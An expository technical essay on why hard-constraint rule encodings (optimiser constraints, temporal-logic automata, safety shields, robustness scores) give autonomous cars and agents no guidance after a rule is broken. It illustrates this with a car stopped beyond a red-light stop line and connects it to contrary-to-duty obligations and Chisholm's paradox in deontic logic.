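# Why hard-constraint rule encodings give no guidance once a rule is broken

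## Prohibitions, violations and the duties that follow them

A hard-constraint rule encoding represents a machine's rules as conditions that every admissible plan must satisfy. Engineers use such encodings for self-driving cars, robots and learning agents, usually to express prohibitions, such as never exceeding a set speed or never entering a certain area. The method works as long as some plan keeps all the rules. Once the machine has broken a rule, or can no longer avoid breaking one, the encoding offers no way to choose between a bad continuation and a worse one. People in that position usually have guidance, because law and everyday morality impose further duties on those who fail to meet a first one. For example, a borrower who returns a library book late owes a fine, and a friend who breaks a promise owes an apology.

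### Planners, hard constraints and shields

A planner is the part of a system that chooses a sequence of actions or a path. In a car, it typically searches for a trajectory (a path with a speed at each point) that is safe, efficient and comfortable. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), the most direct way to add traffic law is to write each rule as a constraint in the optimisation problem the planner solves. A speed limit becomes a maximum planned speed, and a solid lane marking becomes a boundary the path may not cross. A rule about following distance becomes the inequality d ≥ d_min, where d is the gap to the car ahead and d_min is the smallest gap the rule allows.

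These are hard constraints, so the planner rejects any plan that violates one and does not rank violations by severity. If d_min is 10 metres, it rejects a plan in which the gap briefly shrinks to 9.9 metres just as it rejects one in which the gap shrinks to 1 metre. The survey also mentions a softer treatment for rules that a car may break under certain conditions, in which a violation adds a penalty to the plan's cost but does not rule the plan out.

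Some agents have no explicit planner to which an engineer could add constraints. Reinforcement learning, for instance, uses trial and error with numerical rewards to train a policy, a learned mapping from situations to actions. Engineers can constrain such an agent with a shield, a runtime component that blocks or replaces actions that could break a specification. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a shield can mask the unsafe entries when the agent picks from a list of actions, or project the action (move it to a permitted value) when it is a continuous quantity such as a braking force. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni explain in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield can either offer the agent only safe actions or let the agent choose and then correct the choice.

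*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) states that a classical shield ensures that a system never reaches a bad state, provided the system starts in a safe state. The shield allows only actions that lead from safe states to safe states, so a system that is safe now stays safe after every later action. If the system starts outside the safe states, this reasoning does not apply. A classical shield also blocks every action that could later lead to a bad state with any positive probability, which may rule out most of what the agent could do.

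### Two formulas in words

Engineers often write the specification for a planner or a shield in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. A formula is true or false of a path, which is an unending sequence of states. Each state includes details such as the car's position and the colour of the traffic light. The most important operator here is G, for "globally".

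G(not p) means that p is false now and at every later moment. If p stands for "the car is in the junction, beyond the stop line, while the light is red", the formula is true of exactly the paths on which this never happens.

G(q implies p) means that p is true whenever q is true. Let q now stand for "the light is red" and p for "the car is not beyond the line in the junction". The formula then places no restriction on the car while the light is green, because an implication with a false condition counts as true. This is the same prohibition as before in a different form, and a designer can use whichever is more convenient.

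Rules from traffic codes can be written in this notation fairly easily. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) works through the junction rules of the UK Highway Code, including Rule 171. Where a junction has both a stop sign and an unbroken white line, this rule requires drivers to halt before they reach the line. The informal version given before the formula has the same "always, if" pattern: whenever there is a stop sign, the vehicle stops at the junction until there is a safe gap.

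Both formulas can only be true or false. Spending one second beyond the line on red makes the prohibition false of the whole path, just as spending a minute there does.

### Why a norm is not a constraint

A car's maximum steering angle is a constraint because no driver can exceed it, and a plan that requires a larger angle cannot be carried out. The duty to stop at a red light, by contrast, is a norm, a rule that defines ideal behaviour. Drivers can break it, and it still applies to them when they do. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car that tries to obey stop signs but runs one because its brakes have failed. The rule still applies to that car, although the brake failure explains the violation.

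Governatori (2014) notes in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that violations of obligations and prohibitions "do not result in inconsistencies". If a description of the world states that cars always stop at red lights, adding a car that did not stop makes the description contradict itself. With "ought to stop" in place of "always stop", the description stays consistent and describes a world in which somebody did something illegal. Shea-Blymyer makes the same point about norms written as necessities. The norm "in every possible course of events, the car stops at the sign" rules out any course of events in which the car fails to stop, so nobody could break it.

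Researchers disagree about how much this counts against temporal logic. Governatori took it as one reason to doubt that the logic suits real-life norms at all. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) replied in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that the argument defeats only the translation of "obligatory" as "always true", and that nobody should have expected that translation to work. Neufeld and colleagues later adopted a similar position. On their account, G(q implies p) picks out the paths that comply with the obligation, rather than standing for the sentence "p is obligatory when q".

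The reply succeeds as a defence of the formula. Someone can use G(q implies p) to sort recorded drives into lawful and unlawful ones without confusing "is" with "ought". The problem arises when a designer turns the same test into a hard constraint, so that the planner may consider only paths that comply. The planner then treats the red-light rule the same way it treats the steering limit.

Exceptions also differ from violations. In both cases somebody does what a rule ordinarily forbids, but only a violation breaches a duty that applies in the situation. Under the Dutch traffic regulations, a driver must stop at a yellow light unless the vehicle is already so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. A driver who is that close and carries on has broken no rule, because the duty to stop does not apply. Writing exceptions does not remove the need for duties that follow a violation, because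 a list of exceptions covers only the cases that somebody thought of, and a car can also break a rule for no good reason.

### Making violations impossible, or responding to them

Research on societies of software agents distinguishes two ways of getting rules obeyed. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes them as regimentation, which makes violating a norm impossible, and enforcement, which responds to a violation after someone has detected it. For example, a ticket barrier regiments the duty to pay before boarding a train, while an inspector who issues fines enforces it. Hard constraints and classical shields are both forms of regimentation.

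Regimentation is clearly attractive where a single violation may kill someone, but it has drawn both practical and conceptual objections. *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that regimentation presupposes that hard constraints are feasible, which they sometimes are not, and that it ignores circumstances in which an agent had better not follow the norm, such as an emergency that calls for driving above the speed limit. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, make the conceptual objection that agents that cannot break a rule can only comply or stay out, so the rule resembles a rule of chess more than a rule of law. This may matter little to a car maker, since a car does not need to deserve credit for stopping. Their practical objection is harder to dismiss. Regimentation suits a limited and predictable environment, which roads are not, because an agent that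 can perform only permissible actions cannot adapt when an unforeseen situation arises.

Enforcement alone does not guide a car after it has broken a rule. A fine may give the operator a reason to build a better car in future, but a car already standing in a junction needs a rule that specifies whether to stay, back up or drive on.

### Primary and contrary-to-duty obligations

Philosophers and lawyers have long worked with rules of this kind. A primary obligation is the duty an agent should meet in the first place, and a contrary-to-duty obligation is one that comes into force when the agent violates a primary obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: you should not hurt your friend, but if you have, you should apologise; he should not be guilty, but if he is, he should confess. The rationale for these later duties is that most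 people sometimes neglect their primary duties, and what they do afterwards still matters.

The same pattern appears in rules for machines. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a household robot that ought to keep the medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to see that somebody places an order next. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives a driving example. A car must always keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front of it and behind it, and if the vehicle behind comes closer, the car should slow down to open up more space in front. The second rule applies even when another driver caused the violation of the first.

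Some contrary-to-duty obligations limit the damage from a violation, as the extra space in front does. Others compensate for the violation legally. Governatori invents a privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses an illegal collection if the collector destroys the information before accessing it. An organisation that does so ends up in a legal position, although a less ideal one than if it had never collected anything. Governatori calls such duties compensatory and requires that they be triggered by the violation, not by collection alone. Otherwise an agency with a valid court order would have to destroy information it had collected lawfully. Duties of this sort have proved surprisingly hard to express in a formal logic.

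### Past, continuing and unavoidable violations

The right response also depends on whether the violation is already over. A car that ran a red light an hour ago and left the junction can no longer reduce that violation. The only responses left are reporting it, paying or apologising.

Other violations are still going on, and the agent's next action changes how long they last or how bad they become. Whether a violation can continue in this way depends on the type of obligation. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) distinguishes an achievement obligation, which requires the agent to bring something about once before a deadline, from a maintenance obligation, which requires a condition to hold in every state until the deadline. An agent can violate a maintenance obligation repeatedly while it remains in force. The duty to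 keep 10 metres of distance is a maintenance obligation, so each further second at 6 metres is another breach.

A violation can also be certain before it happens. When the brakes fail 20 metres before a stop sign, the car has broken no rule yet, but every course still open to it may involve a breach. A planner that waited for the breach before responding would lose time in which the car could sound its horn or steer towards an empty lane. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports responding earlier. On its view, the duty to apologise for a broken promise becomes actual as soon as it is settled that the promise will not be kept. The encyclopedia also reports a distinction by the logicians Carmo and Jones between what is fixed given the agent's own decisions and what would be fixed whatever the agent decided. A planner should treat a violation as settled only in the second sense. Otherwise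 it could decide to run a red light and then treat the violation as unavoidable.

### A car beyond the stop line

One invented example, with simplified rules and round numbers, will serve for comparing the different encodings. A car stands in a junction, 3 metres beyond the stop line. The light is red and stays red for ten more seconds. The way ahead is free. Three rules apply:

- **Rule P:** do not be beyond the line in the junction on red.
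- **Rule Q:** do not reverse.
- **Rule S:** if beyond the line on red, clear the junction forwards when the way is free.

Rules P and Q are primary obligations, and each fits the pattern G(not p). Rule S is a contrary-to-duty obligation that applies when Rule P is violated. Rule P concerns where the car is, not only when it crossed the line, so a car that is still beyond the line on red is still violating it. Rule P has no exception like the Dutch one for yellow lights, so it makes no difference whether the car braked too late or stopped for a pedestrian who has since walked on. Being beyond the line on red is therefore equivalent to violating Rule P here, and the difficulty with the court order does not arise for Rule S.

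The car can stay, reverse or go forward. The table gives its distance beyond the line at ten samples, one second apart.

| Option | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Samples 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m each time |
| Reverse | 3 m | 1.5 m | 0 m | 0 m each time |
| Go forward | 3 m | 7 m | 11 m | out of the junction |

At 0 metres the car is at the line and no longer beyond it. Rule P also does not cover a car that has left the junction on the far side. The first sample is the same in every row because it records where the car already is, and that sample alone makes Rule P false for all three paths.

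## How to find the states in which prohibitions give no guidance

When every path already breaks Rule P, the planner's behaviour depends on how the designer encoded the rule. An optimiser finds no plan, an automaton rejects every plan, and a shield may block every action or allow every action. A graded score still produces numbers, but they can favour the wrong option. A state is silent under a given encoding if the encoding has no solution there or rates every continuation the same. Some silent states are hard to notice because the software keeps running without reporting an error.

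### An optimiser with no feasible plan

Many cars and robots use model predictive control (MPC). The controller plans a short stretch of the future, carries out the first action of the plan, and then plans again from the new state. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) sets out the optimisation problem in roughly this form:

minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + ℓ_N(x_N)

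subject to x₀ = x_init and x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)

Here x_i is the state at step i, u_i is the action, ℓ is the cost of a step (such as delay or discomfort) and ℓ_N is the cost of the final state. The first condition makes the plan start from the car's present state. The second makes it follow f, a model of how the car moves. Traffic rules enter as further constraints.

The plans that meet every constraint form the feasible set, and the cost function ranks only those plans. If the set is empty, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible and does not rank the plans outside it. Some solvers still return the last plan they tried, but that plan depends on the search method rather than on the rules.

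For the car in the junction, let d be the distance beyond the stop line. Rule P becomes the constraint d ≤ 0 at every sample when the car is in the junction on red. The condition x₀ = x_init fixes d at 3 for the first sample, so the problem requires 3 ≤ 0. No later action can remove this contradiction, so staying, reversing and going forward are all infeasible.

No action can change the present, so the check could start after a grace period, but the length needed depends on the car's speed and the width of the junction. One second is too short, because the three options then put the car 3, 1.5 and 7 metres beyond the line. After two seconds, the reversing car is back at the line and meets Rule P, but Rule Q forbids reversing, so the check still gives no answer. After three seconds, the car that went forward has left the junction and meets both rules. A three-second grace period therefore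 gives the answer that Rule S requires here, but a designer could not rely on it elsewhere.

A car can lack a feasible plan even when it has broken no rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) names three causes: other road users break the rules, the specifications are too restrictive, or the planner's assumptions are false. It gives the example of a broken-down vehicle that blocks the lane. A car behind that vehicle cannot make progress without crossing the lane boundaries.

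A safety margin can have the same effect. Engineers often shrink the set of permitted states to allow for uncertainty. According to *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025), an overly conservative margin can leave a very small or empty set, which makes the constraints infeasible.

### An automaton that cannot leave its error state

A monitoring automaton reads events step by step and changes state in response. Alshiekh et al. (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed shields for learning agents, derived from such automata. Their method applies to safety specifications, which formalize the requirement that "something bad never happens". The paper defines a safety specification as one where every path that breaks it has a finite beginning after which every possible continuation also breaks it. The automaton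 has a set of safe states, and a path satisfies the specification only if the automaton stays in that set throughout.

An automaton for Rule P needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". It moves to "broken" the first time it reads that the car is beyond the line on red, and every later input leaves it there, which makes "broken" a sink state. The car's automaton reaches this state at the first sample. From then on it rejects every action equally, whether the car stays, reverses, goes forward or accelerates into a group of pedestrians.

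This follows from the definition of a safety specification, so a different automaton for the same formula would not avoid it. By contrast, a requirement that something must eventually happen, such as "the car eventually leaves the junction", has no fatal beginning, because the car can still leave after any finite delay.

When a designer combines several rules in one formula, breaking one rule also removes guidance on the others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* uses the example of a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Suppose the valve closes after being open for only one second. This minor breach sends an automaton for the whole specification to its error state, and from then on the automaton treats a flood and a normal water level alike.

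If each rule has its own automaton, breaking one rule doesn't stop the others from giving guidance. For the car in the junction, the automaton for Rule P is in its sink state, but the one for Rule Q still works and rejects reversing. Neither automaton distinguishes between the two remaining options, staying and going forward. A designer can also reset the automaton after each violation, so that violations can be counted and penalized.

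### What a shield allows outside its winning region

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* treats shield construction as a game between the system and its environment. In each round the environment picks an input, such as the movement of another car, and the system picks an action. The system wins if it visits only safe states. The winning region is the set of states from which the system has a strategy that wins against every environment the model permits.

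The region is usually smaller than the set of states in which no rule is broken. A fast car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so a car too close to the edge to stop is outside the region while still on solid ground. In the water tank, up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and possibly none flow out. The valve must stay open for three seconds, so the level can rise by 6 litres before the valve may close. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

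Suppose the valve has nevertheless just opened at 97 litres. No rule is broken yet, and although the environment can force an overflow, it may not do so. If 1 litre flows in and 1 litre flows out each second, the level stays at 97. In a state outside the winning region, a breach may therefore have already happened, be certain to happen, or depend on what others do. For example, a driver who is too close to a junction to stop may still avoid a collision if the crossing traffic slows down. A shield that treats every state outside the region as lost stops giving guidance in such cases, while a breach may still be avoidable.

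The set of allowed actions outside the winning region depends on how the designer wrote the shield. One common definition allows an action only if it keeps the system in the winning region whatever the environment does. Under this definition, the allowed set is empty in any state outside the region where no rule is broken yet, because a state with an allowed action would belong to the region.

If a rule is already broken and the model records the breach, as the automaton with a sink state does, the set of allowed actions is again empty. If the model keeps no record, the shield can allow an action that returns to safety in a single step. Leaving Rule Q aside, such a shield would allow no action for a car 3 metres beyond the line. It would let a car 1.5 metres beyond the line reverse and a car 11 metres beyond it go forward, since each is one second from a lawful position.

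Another definition produces the opposite result. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) defines the shield as an implication: if the state is in the winning region and the environment moves as assumed, then the action must respect the system's guarantees. Outside the region the condition is false, so the formula, read literally, allows every action.

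Georgescu and colleagues call the shield's behaviour in this situation undefined, and illustrate it with a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent a flood, and stay off when methane is present, because pumping could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together, and under that assumption a simple strategy satisfies both rules. If they do, the rules require the pump to be both on and off, and neither rule indicates whether a flood is worse than an explosion. The proposed remedy is to detect the broken assumption, pause the agent and repair the specification automatically. The repair first weakens the assumptions, and weakens the guarantees only if no controller could otherwise satisfy them.

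### Absolute and relative risk thresholds

Probabilistic shields allow actions that carry some risk, typically defined as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the action and then acts as safely as possible. A shield with an absolute threshold allows an action if its risk is below a fixed number. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) notes that this can leave the agent with no allowed action, and proposes a relative threshold. Under this threshold, the shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk of any available action, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. The safest action is therefore always allowed.

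Recent shields with absolute thresholds add a fallback for states in which no action meets the threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls such states dangerous, and its shield allows only the lowest-risk actions in them. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows every action whose safety is within a margin κ of the best.

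The table applies these definitions to three invented actions, A, B and C. In the middle column their risks are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. In the last column a breach is certain whatever the agent does.

| Shield | Risks 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | Risks 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold 0.05, no fallback | none | none |
| Absolute threshold 0.05, fallback to lowest risk | A | A, B, C |
| Absolute threshold 0.05, fallback with κ = 0.15 | A, B | A, B, C |
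| Relative threshold, δ = 0.5 | A, B | A, B, C |

While a breach is still avoidable, a fallback or a relative threshold keeps the agent away from the worst action. Neither helps once every action has a risk of 1, because all the actions then tie for safest. Heck and colleagues formally define an action as safe if it does not raise the lowest risk the agent can still achieve. A risk of 1 cannot rise, so their definition also counts every action as safe in that case. The car in the junction belongs in the last column because it has already reached a state that Rule P forbids.

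Relative thresholds also have a drawback before any breach. Heck and colleagues show that they guarantee no particular level of safety. In their example, the specification limits the probability of reaching a bad state to 0.1. The shield allows two risky actions in a row because each passes the test, but together they raise the probability above the limit.

### A score that records only the worst moment

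Signal temporal logic (STL) can score a path against a formula with a number, rather than only true or false. The standard score, called robustness, is positive when the path satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative when the path violates it. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) defines the score of an "always" formula as the lowest score at any moment on the path.

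For Rule P, the natural margin while the car is in the junction on red is the negative of the car's distance past the line.

| Option | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Samples 4 to 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Reverse | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Go forward | −3 | −7 | −11 | not negative | −11 |

Reversing ends the violation after two seconds and staying never ends it. Both score −3 because the violation has already reached 3 metres, and ending it early does not raise the score. Going forward is the only option that meets Rule S, but it has the lowest score because the car must pass through the middle of the junction to get out. A planner that maximises this score and obeys Rule Q would keep the car where it is until the light changes.

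Halder and colleagues found the same problem in their example of the broken-down vehicle. Two of their trajectories leave the lane by the same maximum distance, so they have equal robustness for the lane rule, even though only one returns to the lane afterwards. Halder and colleagues conclude that the standard measures of robustness are unsuitable for choosing the least bad plan, because each measures either the size of a violation or its duration, but not both.

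In the junction, a duration-based score would rank reversing first, going forward second and staying last. However, it also takes a minimum, so one long violation can keep others from affecting the score. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) compares two signals that violate a first subtask equally. One then completes the second subtask and the other slightly violates it, but both get the same time score because the first violation determines it.

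### A ban on entering, after the car has entered

Rule P forbids being in the junction on red. A designer might instead forbid entering it on red, with the rule "at every moment, if the light is red, the car does not cross the stop line into the junction". Both rules require the same thing of a car waiting behind the line.

When the car is 3 metres beyond the line, a planner that checks the ban on entering from the present moment finds that staying, reversing and going forward all comply, because none of them involves another entry. Rule Q excludes reversing, and the ordinary cost function decides between the other two. If it penalises delay heavily, the car clears the junction, but if it penalises acceleration heavily, the car stays in the way of crossing traffic. The designer may see the right behaviour in tests and credit the rule, although the penalty on delay produced it.

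The outcome also depends on when the evaluation starts. If the automaton was already running when the car crossed the line on red, it is in its sink state and rejects everything, while one started a moment later accepts everything. Either way, the formula gives no reason to prefer leaving the junction.

### A lawful plan that leads to an unavoidable breach

A planner can also enter a state in which prohibitions give no guidance by following plans that were each lawful when made. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road, with a no-overtaking sign further ahead. The paper's formula for the rule, G(sign implies rightmost lane), requires the car to be in the rightmost lane whenever it encounters such a sign.

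The planner looks only a short time ahead. As long as the sign lies beyond that horizon, staying in the left lane next to the truck breaks no rule. When the sign comes within the horizon, the car may have too little time and space to complete the pass or drop back behind the truck. In that case, every trajectory it can still drive breaks the rule. More generally, Huang and colleagues note that a car that plans 2 seconds ahead usually cannot deal with a violation 2.1 seconds ahead.

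To look further ahead, Huang and colleagues train a neural network to estimate how well the car will comply with the rules later, and the planner uses this estimate as its cost function. The network also receives the distance to the next no-overtaking sign, up to a sensor range of 100 metres. They report that the system predicted and prevented violations beyond the planning horizon in experiments with German motorway data.

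Foresight of this kind makes the breach rarer but can't always prevent it. At 30 metres per second a car covers 100 metres in 3.3 seconds, which may be too little time to leave the left lane if the car is already halfway along the truck. Once the car passes the sign in the left lane, the formula is false for the whole path, so it gives no reason to prefer finishing the pass quickly over driving next to the truck for another kilometre.

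### Does a correct system ever reach these states?

An engineer could object that a correctly built system never enters a state in which its prohibitions give no guidance, so its behaviour there does not matter. A property from control theory called recursive feasibility supports this objection. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) defines an MPC problem as recursively feasible if feasibility at one time step implies feasibility at all later ones.

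The usual proof requires every plan to end in a terminal set. This set must be control invariant, meaning that from each state in it, some action obeys all the constraints and keeps the system in the set. For a car, the set might contain the states in which the car is stopped in a lawful place. Suppose the planner has a feasible plan of N actions and carries out the first. The remaining N − 1 actions still lead into the terminal set, and one further action keeps the car there. These N actions form a feasible plan for the new state, so the feasible set is not empty. The same argument applies at every later step.

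The proof must start from a feasible plan. *Bridging RL and MPC for mixed-integer optimal control* (2026) states its guarantee for a system that begins in a feasible state, and *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) assumes that the problem is feasible at the start. The car in the junction does not meet this condition, and neither does a car whose driver switches on the automation beyond the stop line or one that a collision from behind has pushed over the line.

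The proof also assumes that the first action leads to the state the model predicted. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that the prediction model and the way new information arrives must match the real system and its sensors. If the road is more slippery than the model allows for, the rest of the old plan may no longer end in the terminal set.

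A suitable terminal set may also be hard to find. According to *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, control-invariant sets are extremely difficult to compute for nonlinear systems. Engineers therefore use approximations, but *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that these are generally not control invariant. The planner can then lose feasibility even with a perfect model. Relaxing the terminal constraint restores a solution but guarantees neither safety nor recursive feasibility.

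*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for a car among human drivers, with a fallback such as controlled braking. The proof assumes that beyond the planning horizon these drivers won't make the fallback unsafe through excessively irrational or deliberately hostile manoeuvres. Some assumption like this is unavoidable because no car can stay safe against every conceivable driver, but real drivers will sometimes violate it.

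Shields depend on similar conditions. Georgescu and colleagues prove that their shield always has an allowed action in states reachable from the initial conditions, provided the environment satisfies the assumptions. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the system can leave the safe set even when every assumption holds. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use sets in which the system can stay for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, up to one run in a hundred may leave the set within those steps. Brorholt and colleagues likewise acknowledge that an agent using their shield can reach states in which the guarantee does not hold, because the shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken.

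The objection therefore justifies building systems that seldom reach states where the prohibitions give no guidance, but not leaving the behaviour in those states unspecified. A theorem of the form "if a plan exists now, one will exist later" does not apply when no plan exists now. Road traffic regularly produces such states, if only because other people break the rules.

### A checklist for silent states

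A designer can look for silent states in a specification on paper, before any simulation or road test.

1. For each prohibition, write down a state in which it is already false. Work out what the encoding returns there: a plan, a report of infeasibility, an empty set of actions or the full set.
2. For each of these states, write down a careful continuation and a reckless one. If both receive the same verdict or score, the state is silent.
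3. Look for states in which no rule is broken yet but no safe action remains. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls such states stuck, and one condition of its safety guarantee is that there are none.
4. List the assumptions about the environment and negate them one at a time. In the mine-pump specification, this immediately turns up the combination of methane and high water.
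5. Check whether the rules can conflict with one another. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, offer a method that explains why no shield can enforce a given specification.
6. For each rule that forbids an event, such as entering or overtaking, ask what it requires after the event. Evaluate the formula once from before the event and once from after it.
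7. For each graded score, make a violation last longer without making its worst moment worse. Then add a second, smaller violation. If the score does not change, it hides differences that may matter.
8. Place the condition that triggers a rule just beyond the planning horizon, like the no-overtaking sign. Work out whether a lawful plan still exists when the condition comes within the horizon.
9. Find the code that runs when the solver fails or the set of allowed actions is empty, and write down what it makes the machine do. In a silent state, this code determines the machine's behaviour.

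## Stating the duty after a violation, and why one compliance formula cannot hold it

A specification for the car beyond the stop line has to keep Rule P in force, apply Rule S because the car is violating Rule P, and not treat Rule S as permission to run red lights. The most obvious way to write this in logic leads to a contradiction. A well-known remedy from philosophy is to rank situations from better to worse, so that the remaining ones can still be compared when the best are no longer possible. Putting both duties into one temporal-logic formula avoids the contradiction but provides no ranking, and the formula then enforces only one of the two duties.

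### Chisholm's four sentences

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963 with four sentences that seem perfectly compatible. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, they concern a man named Jones:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to assist his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
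3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when Jones violates the duty in sentence 1.

Students of the logic of obligation usually start with standard deontic logic, which adds an operator O, "it ought to be that", to ordinary logic. O(p) is true in a situation if p is true in all of that situation's ideal alternatives, the situations in which everything is as it ought to be. Deriving the contradiction requires two axioms. The distribution axiom lets us infer "O(p) implies O(q)" from O(p implies q). Axiom D is "O(p) implies not O(not p)", so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

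Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(g) | sentence 1 |
| 2 | O(g implies t) | sentence 2 |
| 3 | not g implies O(not t) | sentence 3 |
| 4 | not g | sentence 4 |
| 5 | O(g) implies O(t) | line 2 and the distribution axiom |
| 6 | O(t) | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O(not t) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | not O(not t) | line 6 and axiom D |

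Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other because of the steps in lines 6 and 7, each of which derives an unconditional duty from a conditional one. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) gives the usual names for these steps. Line 6 uses deontic detachment, which combines a conditional duty with a duty to make its condition true, and so gives Jones's duty if he behaves as he should. Line 7 uses factual detachment, which combines a conditional duty with the fact that its condition is true, and so gives his duty given how he is behaving.

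The junction produces the same contradiction once a designer adds the obvious rule for a waiting car:

1. The car ought not to be beyond the line on red.
2. It ought to be that if the car is not beyond the line, it does not drive forward.
3. If the car is beyond the line and the way is free, it ought to drive forward.
4. The car is beyond the line and the way is free.

By deontic detachment the car ought not to drive forward, and by factual detachment it ought to.

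*Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) explains why such a conflict leaves no ideal alternatives. If Jones ought to tell his neighbours and also ought not to, then any ideal alternative would have to be one in which he both tells them and does not, which is impossible. This lack of ideal alternatives is the logical counterpart of the optimiser's empty feasible set.

Dropping axiom D makes the four sentences formally consistent but no more useful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a single such conflict then makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. A statement about all ideal alternatives is trivially true when there are none. For the car, staying, reversing and going forward would each be both obligatory and forbidden, so the logic would not distinguish between them.

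Another quick fix is to rewrite sentence 3 as O(not g implies not t), with the whole conditional inside the operator, which also removes the contradiction. According to the encyclopedia, however, the rewritten sentence already follows from the primary obligation. Jones goes in every ideal alternative, so "Jones does not go" is false there and the implication is true. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if Jones does not go, he burns down his neighbours' barn. Because the primary obligation implies a conditional like this for any action, these conditionals give Jones no guidance about what to do if he does not go.

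Another problem remains even without axiom D. From O(g) and O(not t), the logic derives O(g and not t), so Jones ought to go and not tell anyone, which is the opposite of the advice in sentence 2. In the encyclopedia's own example, the logic derives that you ought to keep a promise and apologise for not keeping it. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity.

### A ranking that survives the violation

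Loewer and Belzer write in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that philosophers took Chisholm's puzzle to show that conditional duties need their own operator. This operator is called dyadic because it has two places. O(p|q) means that p ought to be the case given q.

One way to define it uses a ranking of situations from better to worse. O(p|q) is true if p is true in the best of the situations where q is true. The unconditional O(p) is the special case in which q places no restriction, so that all situations are compared. For Jones, this ranking fits the first three sentences:

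1. Jones goes and tells his neighbours.
2. Jones goes without telling them.
3. Jones stays at home and does not tell them he is coming.
4. Jones stays at home after telling them he is coming.

In the best situation overall, Jones goes, so O(g) is true. In the best situation where he goes, he also tells them, so O(t|g) is true. In the best situation where he stays at home, he does not tell them, so O(not t|not g) is true. All three remain true when Jones in fact stays at home.

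Standard deontic logic only divides situations into ideal and non-ideal ones. When Jones stays at home, every situation still open to him is non-ideal, and the logic does not compare them. The ranking still places staying at home without raising false hopes above staying at home after raising them.

The ranking operator allows deontic detachment but not factual detachment. O(g) and O(t|g) together give O(t), because the best situations overall are also the best of those in which Jones goes. But the fact that Jones stays at home does not turn O(not t|not g) into O(not t), so the contradiction cannot arise. Loewer and Belzer note that philosophers proposed two quite different kinds of dyadic operator, each capturing only part of how "ought" behaves.

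Without factual detachment, someone has to choose which facts go into the condition before Jones can know what to do now. Under the ranking, Jones should tell the neighbours if there is no condition, but should not tell them if the condition is "Jones is not going". A planner should include only facts it can no longer change, which excludes its own bad decisions.

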